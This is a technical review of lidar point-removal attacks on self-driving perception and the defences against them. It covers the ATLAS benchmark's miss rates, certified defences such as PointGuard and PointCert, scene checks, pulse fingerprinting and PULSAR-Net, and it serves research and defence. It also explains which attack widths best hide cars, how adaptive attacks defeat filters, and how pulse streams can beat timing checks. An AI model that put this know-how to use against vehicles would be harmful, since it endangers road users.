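ATLAS, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, simulates laser removal on recorded drives. It uses 195 sequences from Waymo Open, each about 20 seconds long. The program picks a vehicle as the target, follows it from scan to scan, and removes points from a sector centred on it, 16° high and 10° to 60° wide. Clean and attacked scans alternate in blocks of 32, each lasting about 3.2 seconds.

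The removal rates come from hardware tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. Each point in the sector disappears with the probability they measured for that width. The laser also fires at random in each scan, with a probability that depends on the distance to the target.

The table shows how often each of nine detectors missed the target. CenterPoint and MSF appear twice because Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of each, with different lengths of memory.

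| Detector | Scans used | 10° sector | 20° sector | 40° sector | 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed | | 97% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| CenterPoint | 1 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 85% | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 84% | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| PHiM | 1 | 87% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 84% | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, 4 scans | 4 | 75% | 94% | 84% | 59% |
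| MSF, 4 scans | 4 | 73% | 100% | 83% | 53% |
| MSF, 8 scans | 8 | 72% | 99% | 82% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 68% | 99% | 79% | 50% |

A wider attack is weaker because the equipment removes a smaller share of the points. If 290 points would normally fall on a car, a 20° attack leaves none, a 40° attack leaves about six and a 60° attack leaves about 29. Those 29 points were often enough for a detector to find the car. The 10° attack is too narrow to cover the whole rear of a car closer than about 10 metres.

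The result for 20° is not very surprising, because a detector that uses one lidar scan has nothing to detect on a car when all of the car's points are missing. The results for the wider sectors are more informative about the detectors.

The rates also match those for a vulnerable sensor, Hesai's AT128. The XT32 lost only 38% of its points over 60°, so the same attack on it would leave about 180 of 290 points and presumably hide far fewer cars.

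The scoring makes the attack look stronger in two ways. First, it counts a miss whenever no predicted box overlaps the real one with an IoU of at least 0.7, KITTI's strict threshold for cars, so in some misses the detector found the car but misplaced the box. Second, it excludes scans in which the laser fails to fire, so a real attack would cause misses in a smaller share of all scans.

The attack barely changes the usual overall score, mAP. With a 20° sector, CenterPoint missed every target, but its mAP fell only from 65.7 to 62.4, because most objects in the dataset were not targets. A developer who looked only at mAP could overlook the detector's failure to detect the car directly ahead.

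#### Why the camera did not save LoGoNet

LoGoNet missed the target every time when the lidar points in a 20° sector were missing, although the car was still in the camera image. It attaches image features to boxes that the detector has already proposed and to places where there are lidar points. If the lidar provides no evidence of a car, there may be no box or point to attach them to. Zhang and colleagues note that LoGoNet uses the image to enrich lidar data and doesn't explicitly check whether the two sensors agree.

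LoGoNet did somewhat better than the other single-scan detectors at 60°, missing 68% of targets while they missed 71% to 77%. The camera may have helped once some points remained, but LoGoNet differs from them in other ways too. ATLAS tested only one detector that combines camera and lidar, and a system that searches the images separately for cars could react differently.

#### What memory adds

Detectors that use several scans missed 50% to 59% of the targets at 60°, compared with 68% to 77% for those that use one. Using several scans helped much less at 20°, where three of the four detectors still missed at least 99%.

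The timing suggests that these detectors depend heavily on the latest scan. At 40°, the four-scan version of CenterPoint missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan, when its other three scans were still clean. Once all four were attacked, it missed about 90%. After one clean scan, the miss rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three scans in memory still lacked the points. PTT's miss rate fell just as quickly, from about 85% to 10%.

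Detection therefore largely recovers within a tenth of a second after the attack stops. The same dependence on the latest scan limits how much memory helps during the attack. PTT can use 3.2 seconds of earlier detections, but they rarely made up for a scan with no points on the car.

### What reaches the brakes

The studies in this section evaluate only the detector's boxes. In a self-driving car, a tracker would normally keep an object for a while after the detector loses it, and the planner would still account for it. The 2024 work on attacking lidar trackers moved points instead of removing them, so it doesn't show how long a tracker would keep a car whose points were missing.

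Suppose a tracker drops a car after ten scans (one second) without a detection, and misses are independent from scan to scan. At a miss rate of 99%, the detector has a 90% chance of missing the car in all of ten given consecutive scans. The chance falls to 7% at a miss rate of 77% and to 0.1% at 50%. Under these assumptions, a 60° attack that hides a car half the time would do little to a car that the tracker already follows, while a 20° attack could make the tracker drop it. Real misses tend to come in runs because a car looks similar from one scan to the next, so the chances for the weaker attacks are probably higher than these figures.

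Gaps in the attack should also help the tracker. Each time the laser fails to fire, the detector gets a clean scan, and in ATLAS a single clean scan was usually enough to find the car again. A car that the attack hides from the start is more dangerous, because the tracker has no earlier detections to work from. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 53 metres in the 3.2 seconds of an ATLAS attack, more than the 37 metres it needs to react and brake.

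The planner can also make mistakes about an object that stays in view. If missing points turn a car's box to the side, the prediction stage may predict that the car will leave the lane. Wrong path predictions also left Uber's system in Tempe without enough time to stop.

The best physical evidence is still the low-speed collision of the small Autoware vehicle that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked. The vehicle had a complete but simple driving system. The detectors in ATLAS are much more advanced, but they are research models that Zhang and colleagues ran on recordings, where missing a car doesn't affect what the vehicle does next.

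Neither kind of test shows how a commercial robotaxi would respond. ATLAS ran detectors on Waymo's public recordings, but they are not the detectors that Waymo's cars use. Waymo's newest system has several lidars, and a laser that blinds one may leave another unaffected. Its radars could also still detect a car that the lidars miss. Whether the robotaxi then brakes depends on how its software handles a radar return from an area where the lidar shows nothing, and none of these experiments tested that.

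## Defences against missing points

A classifier cannot recover a return that is missing from the scan, so it can only learn to classify objects from fewer points or to rely less on any one of them. Software that checks the whole scene may detect that something is missing, and a defence inside the sensor can sometimes prevent the return from being lost. Researchers have tested most classifier defences against attacks that move points, so the results are often weaker evidence about deletion than they seem.

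### Training on attacked objects

In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training object and teaches the network the correct class for the altered version. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet this way on ModelNet40, with attacks that could shift every coordinate by up to 0.05 in a space two units wide. Under a longer version of the same attack, the adversarially trained PointNet had an accuracy of 16.1%, compared with 1.3% for a normally trained one. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered objects from 88% to about 80%.

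They traced much of the remaining weakness to max pooling. During training, max pooling sends the correction for each feature back to the one point that supplied the largest value, so the other thousand or so points contribute nothing to what the network learns about that feature. They therefore repeated the training with other ways of pooling:

| Pooling in PointNet | Accuracy, unaltered objects | Accuracy under attack |
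|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorted) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorted) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorted) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

The last three sort the values of each feature and learn how to combine the sorted list. Sun and colleagues' DeepSym passes the list through several more layers. With stronger training attacks and no random rotation of the objects, it reached 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for the maximum. The median did worst because it slows down the attack used in training, so training rarely includes the hardest cases.

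Sorting could help against an attacker who deletes a few chosen points but hurt against random loss, because it makes the output depend a little on more points than max pooling does. This is a guess, since Sun and colleagues did not test deletion. In the four-point object used earlier, the first feature has the values 5, 4, 2 and 1. If a network gives them the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 3.7. If the point with the value 4 disappears and the network stretches the remaining three values back to a list of four, as DeepSym does, the sum falls to about 3.3, whereas max pooling would still give 5.

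Training against one kind of change does not reliably protect against another. In the 2019 tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training halved PointNet's error rate under their strongest attack, from 74.2% to 37.1%. Under an attack that moved every point by the same distance, it lowered the rate only from 64.5% to 59.1%. Both attacks shift points, and deleting points differs more from the training attacks than either of them does.

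The obvious defence is to train on objects that have lost their most important points. ISO is too slow for this because, at five seconds per object, attacking 5,000 KITTI objects once in each of 50 training passes would take about two weeks. A developer would probably use the gradient method of Zheng and colleagues instead. Training on random deletions takes little compute, but PointNet already tolerated those deletions on KITTI, so it had less to gain from this training than VoxNet.

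### Filters, and attacks designed to beat them

Other defences clean up the object before or during classification. DUP-Net removes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, then uses a separate network to fill the object back up to 2,048 points. GvG-PointNet++ predicts the object's centre from each part of the object and ignores the parts whose predictions are far off.

Both appeared effective against attackers who did not know about them. An attack designed for plain PointNet reduced its accuracy to zero, but accuracy was 84.5% when DUP-Net processed the points first. Sun and colleagues then designed attacks for the complete system. The filter's keep-or-drop step has no gradient, so they treated the current set of kept points as fixed, calculated gradients for those points, and updated the set at each iteration. This reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero, and although the attack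 had to move the points about twice as far as before, the changes were still hard to see. A standard gradient attack on the coordinates, limited to shifts of 0.01, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%.

GvG-PointNet++ failed because attackers could target its safeguard. An attack that moved points only to disturb the predicted centres made the network discard so many parts of the object that too little remained to classify. With shifts of up to 0.05, accuracy was 5.4% under the ordinary attack and zero under this one.

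The half of DUP-Net that helps against deletion is the network that fills in points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) quotes figures from DUP-Net's developers that show 76.1% accuracy on ModelNet40 after an attacker deleted 50 points, 67.7% after 100 and 57.7% after 150. That attack was not designed against DUP-Net. An adaptive attack would be easy to build, because a search like ISO can run the whole system after each deletion and keep the deletions that lower the system's confidence. The search needs no gradients, so a filter that blocks them would not hinder it.

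Liu and colleagues also tried removing the 100 points with the largest gradients, assuming that an attacker had probably moved them. This is an odd defence against missing points because it removes even more points. Yet on unaltered objects from 16 easily distinguished classes, it added only 0.7% errors. The ranking ignores whether a point counts for or against the right class, which may be why removing those points did so little harm.

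### Voting on random samples

PointGuard gives a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses which points to delete. It draws a small random sample of an object's points, classifies the sample, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common answer. A deleted point can affect only the samples that would have contained it.

Suppose an object has *n* points, each sample has *k*, and an attacker deletes *r*. The share of the original samples that contain none of the deleted points is

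*q* = C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* points out of *n*. Let *p*₁ be the share of samples that vote for the winning class and *p*₂ the share for the runner-up. At worst, every sample that contained a deleted point had voted for the winner. The winner then loses 1 − *q* of the votes and the runner-up loses none, so the answer is safe if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1 − *q*.

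Liu, Jia and Gong proved that nobody can improve on this bound without assuming something about the classifier.

Now take the rear of a car 20 metres away, with its 290 points, and samples of 16:

| Points deleted | Samples that avoid all of them | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 44 percentage points |
| 30 | 17% | 83 percentage points |
| 65 | 1.5% | 98.5 percentage points |

If 75% of the samples vote "car" and 20% vote "truck", the lead is 55 percentage points. That lead guarantees that deleting any ten lidar points won't change the answer, but it doesn't guarantee this for 30. The post in the earlier example hid about 65 lidar points, and practically every sample would have to vote "car" to certify the answer against a loss that large. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, with 22 lidar points, a sample of 16 leaves out a particular deleted point only 27% of the time.

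Smaller samples are less likely to include deleted points. With eight points per sample, 13% of samples would include none of the 65 deleted points. But the network then has to recognise a car from eight points, and the lead shrinks when it fails. Liu, Jia and Gong found that training the network on small samples helped substantially.

A car on the road receives the object only after the attack, so it must determine whether the missing points could have changed the vote. If ten of the 290 points are missing, the remaining 280 supply only 56% of the samples that the full object would have had, and the other 44% might all have gone to another class. The winning class must therefore lead by more than 0.44/0.56, or 78 percentage points, among the samples the car can draw. If more than about 11 points are missing, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The published figures are for the easier case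 in which the certifier starts from the intact object.

On ModelNet40 objects with 2,048 points, PointGuard was correct and certified for 73.4% of objects against any 50 deletions, 64.3% against 100 and 53.5% against 150. These results are only about three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's under one particular attack, and they hold whichever points are deleted. The certification has a small chance of error because PointGuard estimates the votes from 10,000 samples. However, 150 points are only 7% of the object, while Wicker and Kwiatkowska deleted 25% or more on KITTI.

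Liu, Jia and Gong also ran Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack on an undefended PointNet, whose accuracy under attack was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy. They concluded that existing deletion attacks are too weak. They may be right, and ISO's time limit and confidence rule also suggest this, but the comparison can't establish it. Certified accuracy is a minimum, so an undefended network's true accuracy under deletion could be higher than the accuracy that can be proved for PointGuard.

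#### PointCert

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the element of chance by using a fixed formula on each point's coordinates to sort the points into separate groups. It then classifies each group and counts the votes. Deleting a point affects only one group, whose vote may switch from the winner to the runner-up, reducing the winner's lead by two. The answer is safe if the number of deletions is less than half the lead, or exactly half if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.

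With 400 groups, PointCert correctly classified 79% of ModelNet40 objects, each with 10,000 points, and certified that changing any 50 points in any way would not alter the result. The same guarantee covers 100 points if the attacker can only delete them, because deleting a point affects one group, while moving it can affect two. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report 0% for PointGuard against 50 arbitrary changes, but they had set it to sample 256 points to match the two methods' accuracy without an attack. A sample of 256 points avoids all 50 changed points only 27% of the time. The bound for arbitrary changes requires more than half, so PointGuard would have scored zero with any classifier.

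On sparse objects, however, PointGuard might well do better than PointCert. If PointCert split the 290-point car into 18 groups of about 16 points, a unanimous vote would be safe against at most nine deletions. PointGuard can certify more than that with a lead of 55 points. PointCert also did worse than PointGuard in practice once an attack had deleted thousands of points, because its groups shrink while PointGuard's samples stay the same size.

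Both defences are slow. PointCert took up to half a second per object, the time it takes to make five lidar scans, and PointGuard classifies 10,000 samples per object. Neither was tested on KITTI objects. The tests used digital shapes and indoor scans, which in most cases had at least seven times as many points as the car in the example.

### Does the gap have a cause?

A defence that uses the whole scan has more information than a classifier, because solid objects affect which points appear behind them. Researchers first used this to detect false objects. A real car blocks the laser, so few points should appear inside or behind it, whereas a fake car made of a few dozen injected points lets the other pulses through to the road. The defence in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* checks for such violations of occlusion, and a later one, Shadow-Catcher, examines the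 shadow behind each detected object.

Checks that start from a detected object cannot find one whose points have been removed, because there is no box to check. The software must instead search the scan for a shadow with no object to cast it. KITTI's lidar sits 1.73 metres above the road, so a pulse that just clears the roof of a 1.5-metre-high car 20 metres away would not reach the road for well over 100 metres. The sensor detects road surface only to about 50 metres, so the car hides all the detectable road behind it. If an attacker removes the car's points, the visible road in that direction still stops at 20 metres, while the road on both sides continues. An attack that removes every return in a sector leaves a more obvious gap, because the nearby road disappears too.

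Harmless surfaces such as puddles, very dark paint and mirrored glass also leave gaps. A check strict enough to catch every attack would probably raise many false alarms, and if the car brakes at every alarm, an attacker can stop it by causing gaps on purpose. Scattered deletions like ISO's would be harder to catch, because a few missing points on a car door look like points lost to weak returns.

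Flooding, which scatters false points through the sector, is easy to notice. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* shows that almost no point in a jammed region has a neighbour within 5 centimetres, while real surfaces have many. But two standard outlier filters removed some of the noise without bringing back any object. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that scene checks in general can flag an attack but can't restore a return that the attack replaced.

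#### Remembering what was there

Earlier scans can supply some of what is missing. For ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues built a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking. It keeps a running estimate of which parts of the scene contain something and compares each new scan with it before the detector proposes any boxes. They added it to PHiM, a detector that otherwise uses one scan, and trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data. The table shows how often each missed the target:

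| Width of attacked sector | PHiM | PHiM with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| 20° | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 40° | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 86.8% | 82.3% |

The module lowered the miss rate by about 4.5 percentage points at 60°, where a tenth of the points in the sector survived. In the narrower sectors in the table, where at most 3% survived, it lowered the rate by about two percentage points or less. These gains may not come from the module's memory of the car, because the module also raised PHiM's mAP without an attack from 49.0 to 54.3, and a better detector would probably find more cars from a few lidar points anyway.

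It also made PHiM more likely to accept false cars in five of six tests. In one, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off among their nine detectors, as those that coped best with removed points tended to be the easiest to fool with added ones. PTT, which missed the fewest cars in the 60° removal test, accepted 50% of false cars in the hardest injection test for stationary objects, against 32% for single-scan CenterPoint. Zhang's team suspects the cause is a common training method in which developers paste cars from one scan into another, often in physically impossible places. A detector trained this way learns to accept a car-shaped group of points largely regardless of its surroundings. A defender who trains a detector to find cars from fewer points should therefore test it against false cars too.

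### Saving the return inside the sensor

Laser attacks work because a basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at the right time. Firing at random times makes it hard for an attacker to place a false return at a chosen distance. *D-SLAMSpoof (2026)*, which presents an attack on the software that vehicles use to locate themselves with lidar, recommends sensors with random timing as an effective defence against injected points. Even against injection, the protection is incomplete. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception (2024)* reports that attacks on lidars with random timing still succeeded more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors.

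It does less against removal, because flooding doesn't depend on timing. Hesai's XT32, which marks its pulses, withstood flooding in the tests by Sato and colleagues. But when Sato, Suzuki and colleagues concentrated the interference on the target, even the XT32 lost nearly all the points in a 20° sector.

A lidar can mark its pulses by sending them in pairs and randomly changing the interval between the two. It then accepts only returning pairs with the right interval. An attacker who sends a rapid stream of pulses will still produce some matching pairs by chance. If the stream has a pulse every 100 nanoseconds and the sensor tolerates an error of 20 nanoseconds either way, about 40% of random intervals will match some pair in the stream. At the same tolerance, a stream with a pulse every 40 nanoseconds will match every interval.

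Nonaka and colleagues therefore vary the brightness as well. For each measurement, their chip chooses a random interval Δ*t* and a random ratio *r* between the strengths of the two pulses. It accepts a returning pair only if both match:

|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ ε,

where the primes mark the measured values and τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and dark paint weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip.

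In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, flooding made every measurement fail without the defence, but 73% succeeded with it. KITTI's sensor would get about 22 points from a pedestrian at that distance, so about 16 would remain at that success rate. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimated that an attacker must remove 95% of an object's points to hide it completely, which suggests that keeping 73% would often be enough for a detector to find the object.

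However, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the recordings afterwards, rather than having the chip do this in real time. They tested only the original flooding attack, not the concentrated version, and they note that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require another defence. The ratio also becomes unreliable if the incoming light saturates the receiver, which an attacker could try to cause with a brighter laser.

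#### Recovering returns from the raw signal

A lidar normally records how the light reaching it varies over time, picks the strongest peak and discards the rest. When an attacker floods the sensor with false pulses, the real return is often still in that recording but weaker than the false ones. PULSAR-Net, the method in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, is designed to find it. Many newer lidars measure in several directions at once, with a separate recording for each. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in all of these recordings, whereas real returns arrive at different times. PULSAR-Net uses this difference to label each moment of each recording as empty, real or false. It then erases the false pulses and picks the strongest peak that remains.

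The researchers trained it on simulated recordings, which they made by turning the points in KITTI and nuScenes scans back into pulses and adding an attack across 90° in front of the car. They then tested it on a lidar close to production. The scores are mAP within the attacked area:

| Test | Detector | No attack | Attacked | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, simulated | PointPillars | 57.5 | 0 | 48.3 |
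| KITTI, simulated | PV-RCNN | 74.8 | 0 | 56.1 |
| nuScenes, simulated | CenterPoint | 72.7 | 0 | 59.1 |
| Real lidar, stationary | CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Real lidar, driving | CenterPoint | Not recorded | 0.2 | 63.1 |

With five simultaneous measurements, PULSAR-Net put 90% of the attacked KITTI points back within half a metre of their true distance, compared with 3% without it. When the sensor measured only one direction at a time, PULSAR-Net restored 73%. In the real tests, a detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30 km/h. The detector might have missed some of the remaining 27% even without an attack, but there was no attack-free drive to compare with.

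This is the strongest result so far for a defence against missing points, but it has gaps. Half a metre is a loose standard for a pedestrian, who may be narrower than that. The tests on KITTI recordings assume a sensor that measures neighbouring directions at the same time, as newer models do, so they don't show what would happen on KITTI's own lidar. Nobody has yet reported testing PULSAR-Net against an attack designed specifically to fool it, the kind of test that DUP-Net failed. PULSAR-Net ran at 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a car that has such a card available.

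Lidar that sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency may avoid much of the problem. It compares the returning light with the light it is sending, so it largely ignores light from other lasers. Nonaka and colleagues say its cost is still a barrier for carmakers. Sensor defences of this kind do not help against a post, a mirror or an absorbent patch, because these objects add no false light and often leave no real return to recover.

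### Combining lidars, cameras and radar

A second lidar elsewhere on the car sees the object from a different angle, so a post rarely hides the same points from both. An attacker with a laser would have to hit both sensors. The roadside tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues targeted one lidar at a time, so they did not measure how much harder it is to attack two.

Cameras and radar don't depend on the lidar's returns, but how much they help depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose the lidar misses every car during an attack and the camera misses 5%. Software that accepts an object reported by either sensor misses 5% of the cars, while software that requires both to agree misses all of them. Accepting either sensor's report also means accepting each sensor's false alarms, so a developer might prefer to require agreement or use a rule in between. In the 20° attack in ATLAS, LoGoNet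 behaved much as if it required both sensors to agree.

Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed cover attacks on the step that combines sensor data, and that the field lacks defences that check whether the sensors are consistent with one another. They warn that the combining step is itself a target. In a simulation, they coordinated an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points, and both sensors detected the same nonexistent object. Hiding a real object from both would take a similar effort, since the attacker would have to blind or mislead the camera while removing the lidar points, and deal with the radar too if the car has one.
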